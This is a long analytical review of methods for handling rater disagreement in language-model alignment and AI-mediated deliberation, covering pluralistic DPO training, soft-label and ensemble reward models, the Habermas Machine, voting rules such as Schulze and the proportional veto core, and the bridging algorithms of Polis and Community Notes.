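*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of these choices. The researchers excluded about a quarter of their recruits for failing quality checks, which left 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five exchanges on gender-related subjects and rated the model's replies on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 different replies, with 5,475 ratings for each quality.

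The replies came from an open model without safety training. To get a range of opinions, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, as a believer in patriarchy, as an empathetic person, or with a focus on equality. About three people rated each reply, and they disagreed on about 85% of the replies.

The researchers then used DPO to fine-tune seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, all with weakened or no safety training. They built five training sets from the toxicity ratings and had GPT-4o-mini score the fine-tuned models' answers from 0 (not toxic) to 1 (highly toxic). The table shows the average change in score from the models before fine-tuning.

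| Treatment of disagreement | What the training data contain | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | Every rating | −0.242 |
| Average | The mean rating, rounded to the nearest point | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | The most common rating, with ties broken at random | −0.158 |
| Random rater | One person's rating | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | Only replies that all raters rated the same | −0.039 |

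Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did and about six times as much as requiring full consensus did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement among raters is useful information and that majority votes and consensus filters weaken training by suppressing minority views.

The amount of training data is another possible explanation. Keeping every rating provides 5,475 ratings, while majority voting, averaging and choosing a random rater each provide at most 1,761. If raters disagreed on 85% of replies, requiring full consensus would leave only about 260. Ali and colleagues acknowledge that this filter leaves fewer examples, but they don't report how many training comparisons each method produced.

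The random-rater condition has one rating per reply, as majority voting does, and the two results are nearly identical, so majority voting gained almost nothing from the other raters. This would fit the idea that the amount of data matters most, but the size of the training set probably doesn't explain the whole gap between majority voting and keeping every rating. Averaging also leaves one label per reply, and it did almost as well as keeping everything.

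A more likely explanation is that three people using a five-point scale often choose three different ratings. No rating then has a majority, and breaking the tie at random amounts to picking one rater at random. If the ratings are 2, 4 and 5, the average rounds to 4, which counts as toxic, while the vote could return any of the three. The 53% figure therefore shows that majority voting is a poor way to combine three ratings on a five-point scale, but not how it would perform with ten raters or a yes-or-no question.

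The result for full consensus is even harder to interpret, because the filter removed most of the data. To find out whether it also removed useful opinions, the researchers could have trained another set of models on 260 randomly chosen replies with all their ratings.

Lower toxicity also doesn't show that a model matches people's preferences better. A model that politely refused every question would have a toxicity score near zero. The participants didn't rate the trained models' answers, so it is unknown which of the five versions they would have preferred. The researchers checked GPT-4o-mini's scores against two human experts on 50 responses and found 85% agreement. But a single automatic judge can apply only one standard, and the participants often disagreed about what was toxic.

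Ali and colleagues also converted the ratings to coarser scales. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with a five-point scale, 0.225 with a three-point scale and 0.198 with a yes-or-no scale. The yes-or-no version left out neutral ratings, so it had less data as well as less detail. The researchers also tested the models' general knowledge, mainly to show how capable the models were to begin with. No treatment of disagreement consistently raised or lowered accuracy on this test. For example, full consensus lowered the largest model's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points and raised the smallest model's by 1.3.

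### How the raters' backgrounds affected the models

The participants' backgrounds predicted some of their ratings. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating, and 21% lower odds of giving a higher rating for stereotypical bias. Conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 28% higher odds for sensitivity. Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a higher rating for emotional awareness, and 58% higher odds for sensitivity. People aged 51 to 60 had 41% lower odds than those aged 18 to 30 of giving a higher helpfulness rating. Country made no significant difference to the ratings for any of the five qualities.

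The paper's summary describes these differences in odds as percentage differences in the ratings, which makes them sound larger than they are. If a woman has a 50% chance of giving a rating above some point on the toxicity scale, 18% lower odds would mean a 45% chance for a comparable man.

To see whether these differences carry over into trained models, Ali and colleagues fine-tuned separate models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. Models trained on women's toxicity ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than models trained on men's. For emotional awareness, which GPT-4o-mini marked as present or absent, models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The choice of group had no significant effect on the quality that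 the model wasn't trained on. In a separate experiment, though, training on everyone's toxicity ratings also raised emotional awareness, by 0.068, and training on emotional awareness ratings reduced toxicity.

These results show that the choice of raters affects the finished model, although much less than the choice among the five treatments does. They don't show that one group's feedback makes a better model, because GPT-4o-mini may score emotional awareness more as the White and liberal participants would. If Black participants had judged the models, they might have preferred the ones trained on their own ratings.

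Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was between 0.33 and 0.44 within every group, where 1 is perfect agreement. A model trained on conservatives' ratings therefore still depends on some way of combining their conflicting ratings.

### Keeping the disagreement in the training data

A developer who has several votes on each comparison can use the shares directly as soft labels. If a share p of raters chose A, and A leads B by d points, the loss is

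loss = p × ln(1 + e^(−d)) + (1 − p) × ln(1 + e^d).

Training on soft labels is the same as pooled training when every pair has the same number of votes, so Y would win the five-rater example again. Soft labels let a reward model learn that a comparison was close. But a language model fine-tuned to maximise the reward model's score will still write A nearly every time, even if the reward model has correctly learned that 40% of people prefer B.

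Xiao and colleagues suggest that if 60% of raters prefer reply A and 40% prefer reply B, it would be fairer for the language model to write the two replies in those proportions. But nobody would reliably get the reply they wanted.

Soft labels require several raters per comparison, which most datasets don't have. Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, estimated the missing disagreement by asking Llama 3 70B to judge each pair ten times. From these ten votes they calculated a margin,

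m = |votes for A − 5| / 5,

so a 10–0 vote gives a margin of 1, a 7–3 vote gives 0.4 and a 5–5 vote gives 0. They then changed the loss to ln(1 + e^(m − d)), which makes the reward model aim for a larger lead when the votes agree. If the recorded winner already leads by one point, a pair with a margin of 1 pulls the scores apart nearly twice as hard as a pair with a margin of 0.

The margin doesn't change which response is labeled the winner in the training data. It is also the same whichever response the simulated votes favor. If the human rater chose A and all ten simulated votes went to B, the margin is still 1, and the model learns to prefer A more strongly.

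Padmakumar and colleagues tested this method on 150 comparisons. They asked three people to guess how many out of ten would prefer each response, rather than polling a large group. The correlation between the reward model's predictions and these guesses rose from 0.57 to 0.63 on the 106 prompts with more than one good answer, and stayed at about 0.80 on the other 44. The improvement is small for a test of this size, since a correlation of 0.57 from 106 examples has a margin of error of more than 0.1. Ten answers from the same model may also vary much less than answers from ten people, or vary in different ways.

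Halpern and colleagues train several reward models instead of relying on a single score. They aim for pairwise calibration, which means that the share of reward models preferring A to B matches the share of raters who do. In the five-rater example, two models would be enough. One would rank the responses X, Y, Z with a weight of 60%, and the other would rank them Y, Z, X with a weight of 40%. Together they would reproduce all three votes exactly, which no single set of scores could do.

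Halpern and colleagues' method trains the models in sequence. The first learns from the soft labels, each later one focuses on the earlier models' errors, and the program adjusts the weights after every addition. The method doesn't require information about who gave which vote or which group each rater belongs to. Halpern and colleagues also prove that the number of models needed depends on how much error the developer will accept, and doesn't have to grow with the number of raters.

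In tests on four datasets, one of which used simulated rather than human preferences, two to four models together usually matched the votes on new prompts better than any single model could, and improvement slowed after about six. The comparison treats a single model's preference as all or nothing. If 70% of raters prefer A, a model that scores A higher counts as predicting 100%, however small the gap. A single model that can express a 70% preference would be a stronger baseline, and it could match the vote exactly on an isolated pair.

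You also can't tell from the shares what the underlying groups want. Suppose every comparison among X, Y and Z splits 50–50. Half the raters may rank them X, Y, Z and the other half Z, Y, X, which makes Y everyone's second choice. The splits would be the same if half ranked them Y, X, Z and the other half Z, X, Y, but then X would be everyone's second choice. A calibrated set of models could represent either population, so a developer looking for a compromise might choose the wrong response.

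Once the developer has the reward models, it can fine-tune a separate language model for each one. Halpern and colleagues suggest letting users choose between these models, picking one at random according to the weights, or showing several of their answers together. The developer can also combine the answers into a single consensus statement. On highly contested subjects, however, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than trying to mirror the population.

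## Generating a statement that a group will endorse

A developer who merges or filters labels can only choose among responses that already exist. If group A prefers response X and group B prefers response Z, one group won't get the response it prefers. But a language model can write a new response, which might keep what group A liked about X and leave out what group B objected to. Both groups can then read it and say whether they agree with it.

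Bakker and colleagues built a system of this kind at DeepMind, using a language model called Chinchilla. They asked 3,211 people in the United Kingdom, in 746 small groups, about political questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The finished system handled each question in five steps:

1. Four or five people each write a short paragraph giving their opinion.
2. A fine-tuned version of Chinchilla reads the opinions and writes 16 candidate statements on behalf of the group.
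3. A reward model reads one person's opinion and one candidate, and predicts how much that person would agree with it. For five people and 16 candidates, it makes 80 predictions.
4. A welfare function turns each candidate's five predictions into one score for the group.
5. The program selects the candidate with the highest score, and the participants rate it from 1 to 7 for agreement and for quality.

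The reward model needs the person's opinion because it has to score the same statement differently for different people. It can predict that one person will like a statement and another will hate it, so nobody has to merge their judgements before training. The merging happens in step 4, using a rule that the developer can see and change.

The researchers used the quality ratings to fine-tune the writing model and the agreement ratings to train the reward model. For the writing model, they chose statements with an average quality rating of at least 6, whether or not people agreed with them, because they wanted the 16 candidates to take a range of positions. For the reward model, each participant rated six statements per question, which gives 15 pairs, and the researchers dropped any pair whose ratings differed by a point or less. Participants also rated every statement twice, so the researchers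 could leave out people whose answers were unreliable.

### Choosing with a welfare function

The welfare functions that Bakker and colleagues considered belong to one family. If u_i is the predicted agreement of person i and there are n people, then

W = [(u_1^(1−α) + … + u_n^(1−α)) / n]^(1/(1−α)).

The number α sets how much the function favours the people who agree least. At α = 0, W is the mean. At α = 1, W is the nth root of the product of the scores, which ranks statements in the same order as the product. As α grows without limit, W approaches the lowest score in the group.

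In the earlier example with four raters from group A and one from group B, the A raters gave X a 7 and Y a 5, while the B rater gave X a 1 and Y a 4.

| Welfare function | α | X | Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 5.8 | 4.8 | X |
| Product | 1 | 7⁴ × 1 = 2,401 | 5⁴ × 4 = 2,500 | Y |
| Minimum | ∞ | 1 | 4 | Y |

The choice switches from X to Y at an α of about 0.97, so Y only narrowly wins under the product. If the B rater had given X a 2, X's product would have been 4,802 and X would have won easily. The product also depends on how the scale is numbered. Relabelling the seven points as 2 to 8 doesn't change anyone's opinion, but the products become 8,192 for X and 6,480 for Y, so X wins. This renumbering doesn't change which one wins under the mean or under the minimum.

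Bakker and colleagues tested all three functions by generating statements with each one and asking participants to rate them. If the functions worked as intended, the statements chosen by the mean should have had the highest average ratings, and those chosen by the minimum should have had the highest ratings from each group's least satisfied member. Changing the function made no reliable difference to either rating. In the only comparison that differed from chance, the least satisfied members preferred the statements chosen by the mean to those chosen by the minimum.

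The researchers suggest that choosing by the mean already raised agreement among the people who agreed least, so all three functions tended to favour the same statements. The functions can favour different statements only if the candidates include something like X, which four people like very much and the fifth strongly dislikes, and a model trained to write sensible joint statements may seldom produce one. The reward model's training may also have contributed. It learned from pairwise comparisons, which show how much more a person likes one statement than another, but not whether that person's 3 means more agreement than someone else's 2, and the minimum depends on that comparison between people.

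The null result therefore applies to statements like these. A developer ranking ordinary chatbot replies may have many candidates like X, so the choice of welfare function could still affect which one ranks first.

### What the 2022 system achieved

Chinchilla is now several generations old, so its results are mainly of historical interest. In one test, groups of four rated three generated statements and one another's opinions. Participants rated their favourite statement above their favourite opinion 65% of the time, and 59.5% of the time on topics kept out of training. The opinions were fairly easy to beat, because participants had written them to explain their own views, not to persuade others.

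About half the rounds in the main test were divisive, meaning that at least one person took the opposite side of the question from the rest. On 40.8% of these, the system wrote a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. Chinchilla did so on 33.8% using only a written prompt, without fine-tuning or selection. Fine-tuning and selection therefore added about seven percentage points, and the margins of error overlap. On the other 59% of divisive rounds, the trained system's statement did not get everyone's agreement, even though the groups had only five members.

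Bakker and colleagues also generated some statements without using everyone's opinion, and didn't tell the participants. People whose opinions had been left out agreed with the statements 0.47 points less on the seven-point scale than people whose opinions had been included (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.73). The two groups rated the quality of the statements about the same.

People outside the group are like those excluded participants, because the system didn't use their opinions either. If group members rate their own statement 5.5 on average, similar people elsewhere would probably rate it about 5. The excluded participants came from the same recruitment platform as the other participants, so the gap could be larger for people who differ more from the group. A developer who reports only the group's ratings will probably overstate how much the target population agrees with the statement.

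### The Habermas Machine

Several of the same researchers developed the system into the Habermas Machine. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments that tested it with 5,734 participants. The researchers named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement.

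The new system replaces the welfare function with a simulated election. It still writes 16 candidates, but the reward model now predicts how each person would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The system repeats this several times to produce a shortlist. The participants themselves then rank the shortlist, and the same voting rule picks the group's statement. Each person criticises that statement in private. The system writes new statements that take the critiques into account, and the participants rank those, then choose between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question, and the participants never talk to one another.

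The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares the options two at a time. If the majorities form a cycle, it compares chains of victories, and a chain's strength is the smallest winning vote count in it. In the earlier example with 23 voters, P beat Q by 12 to 11, Q beat R by 13 to 10, and R beat P by 15 to 8. P's win over Q has a strength of 12. Q's chain to P runs through R and has a strength of 13, the smaller of 13 and 15, so Q finishes above P. Q also finishes above R, because its direct win has a strength of 13 and R's chain to Q through P has a strength of 12. Q therefore wins overall.

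The researchers wanted a rule that ignores clones, meaning nearly identical statements. If the system writes ten of them, voting for a favourite could split their supporters and let a less popular statement win. Rankings also avoid comparing one person's scores with another's, but they don't record how strongly anyone feels. With four A raters and one B rater, X beats Y and Z by 4 to 1, so the Schulze method picks X, as the mean does. Under the Schulze method, the B rater's score of 1 counts no more against X than a 4 would have.

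### Comparison with human mediators

Tessler and colleagues compared the system with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and making one member of each group the mediator. The mediators had some training for the task and could earn a generous bonus, but they weren't professionals. Participants saw one statement from the mediator and one from the system, and preferred the system's 56% of the time. The odds of a higher endorsement rating were 36% higher for the system's statement, so if a mediator's statement had a 50% chance of reaching some level of endorsement, the system's would have about a 58% chance.

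That is a modest advantage over amateurs. The system's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, but they still received more endorsement after the researchers adjusted for length. The experiment didn't include critiques, so it compared only first drafts.

The critiques helped. In three other sets of groups, participants preferred the revised statement to the original 64% to 68% of the time. People might prefer a second draft because they have put work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment in which everyone wrote critiques but the system used them for only some of the statements. Participants still ranked the statements based on critiques higher.

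### How much weight minorities got

Tessler and colleagues also estimated how much the minority in each group influenced the statement. They used a language model to convert every text into a list of numbers and drew a line between a sentence agreeing with the proposal and one disagreeing with it. Each opinion and each group statement then had a position on that line. They calculated what mixture of majority and minority opinions would best reproduce the group statement's position.

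People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average. Their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. The weight probably rose because the first statements leaned towards the majority and the minority used their critiques to object.

These weights measure influence on the text, not agreement with it, so the minority can still reject a statement that has moved towards their view. The measure is also rough, because an opinion's position on the line explained only 41% of the variation in how strongly its writer said they agreed with the proposal. Outside readers who compared the system's statements with those of the human mediators found no significant difference in how well each included the minority's view.

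### Agreement that the process creates

Participants also changed their minds. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 3–2 scores 20 and a group split 4–1 scores 60. After using the system, groups scored about eight points higher on average. One person joining the majority in a group of five raises the score by 40 points, so the average change is equivalent to one such switch in every five discussions. In a comparison experiment, people read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator, and their groups didn't become less divided.

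The change may have little to do with AI. An exploratory analysis found a similar shift in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, which suggests that a good joint statement can bring people closer to agreement whoever writes it.

This complicates matters for a developer who wants to know what a population prefers. The participants' opinions after the process are no longer a sample of public opinion, because the public hasn't been through it. The clearest example is the online citizens' assembly that the researchers ran in 2023. The Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that organises such assemblies, recruited 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. They discussed nine subjects, including immigration, Brexit and the prison population, in three weekly sessions.

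Before the discussions, 39% of the participants agreed that the UK should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country, and afterwards 51% did. Agreement that the country should try to reduce the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and they found no sign that the statements' slant had caused the shifts. A developer who used the 51% to report that most people favour an easier asylum policy would be describing what participants thought after an hour of mediated discussion. The better estimate for everyone else is still 39%.

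The earlier experiments mostly used people from a crowdsourcing platform, but the assembly used a representative sample. Endorsement was similarly high, and the groups became less divided in the same way. This shows that the process works on a broader range of people. A representative sample doesn't make any single statement representative, because each statement came from a small group and was rated by the same people it was written for.

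### Whether writing or selection did the work

The systems have two main parts, a model that writes candidate statements and a procedure that selects one. Researchers can test how much each part contributes by removing it, which is called an ablation.

In the 2022 study, Bakker and colleagues found that fine-tuning contributed more than the selection step. Fine-tuning raised the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 49% compared with a prompt that included examples, and adding the selection step raised the odds by another 13%. On unfamiliar topics, the increases were closer, at 42% and 30%. In ablations of the Habermas Machine with 1,692 participants, Tessler and colleagues found the reverse, with the simulated election contributing most to the groups' endorsement.

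The two results don't have to conflict. Selection can only help if the candidates differ and the reward model can predict which ones people will like, and both conditions may have changed between the studies. The later reward model learned from people's rankings of the statements, although it was much smaller, with 1.4 billion parameters.

The LessWrong explainer *habermas machine* describes a test from the study's supplementary material in which the researchers prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general model far larger than the study's reward model, to predict how participants would rank statements. Gemini did better than chance but consistently worse than the reward model. The test measured only prediction, not writing, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old. A developer building such a system today might reasonably use a current model to write the statements, spend the money on collecting rankings, and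 then run the ablation again.

### Giving minorities a guarantee

The minority weights of 0.29 and 0.36 are averages over many groups, so they don't guarantee the minority any protection in a particular group. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Schulze method is the wrong rule for this purpose because it lets even a slight majority override everyone else. In its example, a model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, a rule that ignores clones treats them as a single option, and the insulting statement wins if a narrow majority prefers it.

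They propose choosing from the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. Each group of voters can block a share of the statements equal to its share of the population. More exactly, a group that makes up a fraction t of the voters can block a statement if its members all prefer the same alternatives to it, and those alternatives make up more than a fraction 1 − t of all the statements. The core is the set of statements that no group can block.

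With five people and 16 candidate statements, one person can block a statement if they prefer more than 80% of the candidates to it, which means at least 13. So each person can block their three least favourite statements. To find a statement in the core, the five people take turns removing the three remaining statements they like least. This removes 15 statements, and the one left is always in the core.

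Under this rule, a lone dissenter can keep out the statements they find worst but can't force the group to adopt their favourite. This protection only works if the list of candidate statements is reasonably long. If X, Y and Z were the only candidates, the B rater would have to prefer more than 80% of them to X to keep it out. They could prefer at most two of the three, so X would stay in the core.

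Language models can write an almost unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues define a version of the core for samples. It allows a small error, ε, so a group can block a statement only if it prefers slightly more of the alternatives than its size would otherwise require. They prove that the number of statements and judgements needed grows roughly with 1/ε², so halving the error takes about four times as many. In tests where ChatGPT simulated the preferences of different personas, the Schulze method sometimes chose statements far from the core. Statements that a language model wrote specifically as common ground usually did well, but they did much worse when the model wasn't properly tuned to the population.

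These experiments did not test the rule with real groups. The researchers also acknowledge that a minority's power to block depends on which statements the model tends to write. If 40% of the candidate statements insult a group that makes up 20% of the voters, its members can't block all of them. Whoever chooses the model and the prompt therefore helps decide how much protection the minority gets.

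Fish and colleagues' method, generative social choice, produces a set of statements that represents the population proportionally, rather than a single statement. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) outlines the procedure. To represent n people with k statements, the program generates a statement, adds it to the set, and marks the n/k people who support it most as satisfied. It then repeats this with the remaining people.

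Suppose 80 people belong to group A and 20 to group B, and the set has five statements, so each statement represents 20 people. If the members of each group mostly agree among themselves, four statements will represent group A and one will represent group B. With only two statements, each has to represent 50 people. The first would represent 50 members of group A, and the second would represent the other 30 along with all 20 members of group B. With n people and k statements, a minority can therefore be sure of getting its own statement only if it has at least n/k members.

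Chooi and colleagues point out that this gives minorities a guarantee but doesn't find common ground within any single statement. The method suits a model that answers a contested question by setting out the main views, but it doesn't help a company that needs one policy on whether the model should answer.

### Stand-ins for participants

The Habermas Machine's experiments used groups of up to five people. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a newer model could read a thousand opinions at once, but people would still have to write them, read the drafts and reply. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies this work as the remaining limit on such systems, because an AI mediator saves time for the organiser but not for the participants. It instead has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

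In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) propose that replacing a person with a good representative should lead to final statements that are equally good, on average, for everyone in the group. They prefer this standard to requiring the representative to write exactly what the person would have written. They argue that the exact-match standard asks for too much, because a representative may phrase things differently without affecting the result, and also too little, because small differences can add up over several rounds of drafts and critiques.

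For example, suppose someone opposes a sugar tax and would have told a long story about their corner shop. A representative that writes only "this would hurt small shops" is good enough if the group ends up with an equally acceptable statement, but one that tells the story well and leaves out the objection is not. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned language models on data from the consensus experiments to act as representatives, and concluded that this is feasible.

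Representatives could be useful for trying out a procedure before asking real people to take part, but they are much weaker as evidence that anyone agrees. A representative's endorsement is a prediction that the person would endorse the statement, and this prediction is likely to be worst for people unlike those in the training data. The Habermas Machine also uses predictions to narrow down its candidate statements, but the participants then rank the short list themselves and can reject statements the model predicted they would like. A system that uses representatives would need to ask the people represented about at least some of its final statements.

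### Vague statements and polished ones

People may endorse a statement because it says very little. For example, almost anyone could accept that speed limits should balance safety and convenience. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) makes a related objection to the Habermas Machine, that its tests can't distinguish between a group that reasoned its way to common ground and a model that found wording everyone could tolerate.

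The best evidence that the statements aren't empty is that participants whose opinions Bakker and colleagues left out liked them less than participants whose opinions were included. An empty statement should please both groups equally. Outside readers also judged the Habermas Machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators' statements. The system's statements sometimes include specific proposals. For example, in a discussion of compulsory voting that *habermas machine* describes, the system proposed that the government invest in ways to raise turnout without forcing people to vote, which none of the participants had mentioned.

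These replies show that the statements weren't completely empty. But with a gap of half a point, the statements could still be quite vague, and the readers were comparing them with amateurs' work. A more direct test would be to ask people who endorsed a statement what it implies in specific cases. If a group agrees to enforce speed limits more strictly near schools, its members could each be asked separately whether they want cameras there and how large the fines should be. Conflicting answers would mean that they had agreed on the wording but not on the policy.

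*The Deliberative Deficit* recommends an evaluation like the Deliberative Reason Index, which measures whether people who share the same reasons also share the same preferences. This would help establish whether the participants had understood each other, but a developer may not need them to. If the aim is a chatbot answer that most users won't find offensive, wording that everyone can tolerate may be enough, as long as the developer doesn't claim that it settles the question.

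Good writing is harder to rule out as an explanation. Bakker and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know exactly why people preferred their system's statements, which also got more ratings of "excellent" for quality. They argue that the two ratings must measure different things, because leaving out someone's opinion lowered that person's agreement but not their quality rating. That is a fair point about the half-point gap, but it doesn't explain the effect of fine-tuning, which used only quality ratings and still raised agreement more than selection by predicted agreement did. Some of that improvement may come from learning what a joint statement looks like, but some probably comes from better prose.

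Researchers could test whether people endorse a statement for its position or its style by having someone rewrite it in plainer or clumsier language without changing the position. If agreement fell, the raters had been responding partly to the style. Researchers could also have the model that wrote the statement write a polished one for the opposite position. If many of the same people endorsed both, their endorsement of the first would be weak evidence that they supported its position.

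### Speaking for people who disagree

A joint statement usually begins with "we", even though some of the people it refers to may disagree with it. In an example from the paper by Bakker and colleagues, chosen at random from the divisive questions, three people discussed whether to lower speed limits. One said yes, because driving fast causes pollution and deaths. Another thought the higher limits were fine but wanted to reduce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas. The third was mostly happy with the current limits. The system's statement began "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate" and then called for stricter enforcement and more education about fuel efficiency and pollution.

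The statement uses the first person's reasons but drops their conclusion. It also leaves out the second person's wish for lower limits in built-up areas. Only the third person's position appears in full. A measure based on traces of each opinion in the text would detect all three, but a reader who saw only the statement would think that nobody wanted lower limits.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a disagreement instead of expressing a single view, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair or the description accurate. This is a good answer when the statement does describe the disagreement, but it changes what an endorsement means. Someone who gives a 6 to "most of us support the tax, but some think it would hurt poor families" may be for or against the tax, so a developer can't use that rating as evidence that the person wants a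 model to support the tax.

Some critics object to making agreement the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be steered towards consensus. It also summarises Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, target and voting rule all build in a view of what deliberation is for. The example with four A raters and one B rater supports Palomo Hernández's argument, since the same opinions produce X under the Schulze method and Y under the minimum. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes a milder objection. It accepts that the Habermas Machine's findings are statistically sound, but holds that AI should support the human side of deliberation, including the relationships between participants.

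A developer can avoid the worst misrepresentation with fairly little effort, because the system already collects everyone's ratings. It can publish the number of people who endorsed each statement, let people who didn't endorse it add a sentence of their own, and count the people who left before the end. In the discussion of compulsory voting, the one participant of five who still disagreed had stopped taking part by the time the group revised its statement.

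## Requiring agreement across opposed groups and writing principles from it

Suppose 80 people belong to group A and 20 to group B. One statement has the support of 90% of group A but only 10% of group B, while another has the support of 70% of each group. Overall, 74% support the first statement and 70% support the second, so a developer who ranks statements by total approval will choose the first, even though few people in group B support it.

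Cross-group rules instead require an item to have support from people who usually disagree. Two widely used examples come from Polis, an online tool for public consultations, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X.

### Scoring statements by group

In Polis, participants vote on short statements and can add statements of their own. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* defines the score as the product of each group's estimated support:

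score = P_A × P_B × …, where P_g = (agree votes in group g + 1) / (all votes in group g + 2).

The added 1 and 2 set the estimate to 50% for a group that hasn't voted yet. If everyone votes on both statements, the results are:

| Statement | Overall support | P_A | P_B | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | 73/82 = 0.89 | 3/22 = 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Second | 70% | 57/82 = 0.70 | 15/22 = 0.68 | 0.47 |

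This score is the same product used as a welfare function in the previous section, but it multiplies groups' approval instead of individuals'. Each group counts equally, whatever its size, so the score is less sensitive to who is in the rater pool. If the pool had 50 people from each group, the first statement's overall support would fall from 74% to 50% and the second would have more total approval, but the two statements' scores would barely change.

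The score depends on the number of groups. A statement with 75% support in every group scores 0.56 with two groups and 0.24 with five, so a cutoff that suits one consultation may be too strict for one with more groups.

Polis finds the groups from the votes alone, using a standard method described in *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024). It first uses principal components analysis to reduce each person's votes to two numbers, which place people who vote alike close together on a map. It then uses k-means clustering to divide the map into groups. The clustering assigns each person to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

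The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no single right way to find these groups. The choice of method can reverse the result, because the rule protects group B only if the program identifies it as a group. Suppose people's votes differ mainly on another subject, and the program produces two groups that each contain 40 people from A and 10 from B. The first statement then has 74% support in both groups and the second has 70%, so the first wins by about 0.55 to 0.49.

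### How Community Notes decides what to show

Volunteers on X write notes to correct misleading posts, and other volunteers rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). X originally used a majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that X switched to a "bridging" rule in March 2022 and announced the change to raters in a banner. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

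X's program first fits a model that predicts every rating:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the general level of ratings, and i_u is how generous rater u tends to be. The note's intercept, i_n, is how helpful people find note n whatever their viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a line, and their product raises the prediction when the two are on the same side of zero. The program estimates these positions from the ratings, with no information about anyone's politics, so raters who judge the same notes alike end up close together. In practice, the line mostly runs from the political left to the political right.

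Suppose that raters on the left are at −1, raters on the right are at +1, μ is 0.5 and nobody is unusually generous. If 90% of the left and 10% of the right rate a note helpful and the rest rate it not helpful, the best fit (ignoring the model's penalties on large values) is f_n = −0.4 and i_n = 0. A note that 70% of each side rates helpful has f_n = 0 and i_n = 0.2. The second note has the higher intercept even if 80% of the raters are on the left.

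In this simplified case, the intercept is the average of the two sides' approval minus 0.5, so strong support on one side can partly make up for weak support on the other. A note with 100% approval on the left and 40% on the right would have an intercept of 0.2, the same as the 70–70 note. The Polis product would rank it lower, with a score of 0.40 compared with 0.49 for the 70–70 note.

X shows a note publicly when its intercept is above a set threshold and it passes several other checks. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), a study of data from June 2026, lists a limit of 0.5 on the size of the note's viewpoint factor, a minimum number of net helpful ratings, and filters based on raters' track records and the reasons they give. X also runs separate versions of the model for particular topics and groups. The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoint factors,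 so it tends to attribute approval to shared viewpoint when it can.

### Notes that never reach agreement

Few Community Notes get enough agreement from raters to be published. Andreou and Sirivianos put the published share at 10.85% worldwide, and *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports that raters reached a consensus on 11.5%. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) found that 30.2% of notes that initially qualified later disappeared, especially notes on subjects such as health and politics.

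A note can fail because too few people rated it or because the raters were divided. Figures in the R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers September 2025 to March 2026, suggest that division matters more, at least for notes written by AI, although the report emphasises the shortage of ratings. The 24 active AI accounts wrote 31,464 notes, and 71.5% of these, or about 22,500, never got a verdict. Of those unresolved notes, 7,040 had too few ratings. A filter blocked the other 15,500 or so, roughly half of everything the AI accounts wrote, because their support came from one side. One-sided support can also mean that the other side hasn't voted, so some of the blocked notes might still pass if more people from that side rated them.

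Of the notes people wrote, X showed 5.7% of the political ones, compared with 8.9% overall. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* reports that many accurate but politically sensitive notes never qualify to be shown. Andreou and Sirivianos cite Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's comparison of 13 countries, which found too little moderation of polarising content around recent elections.

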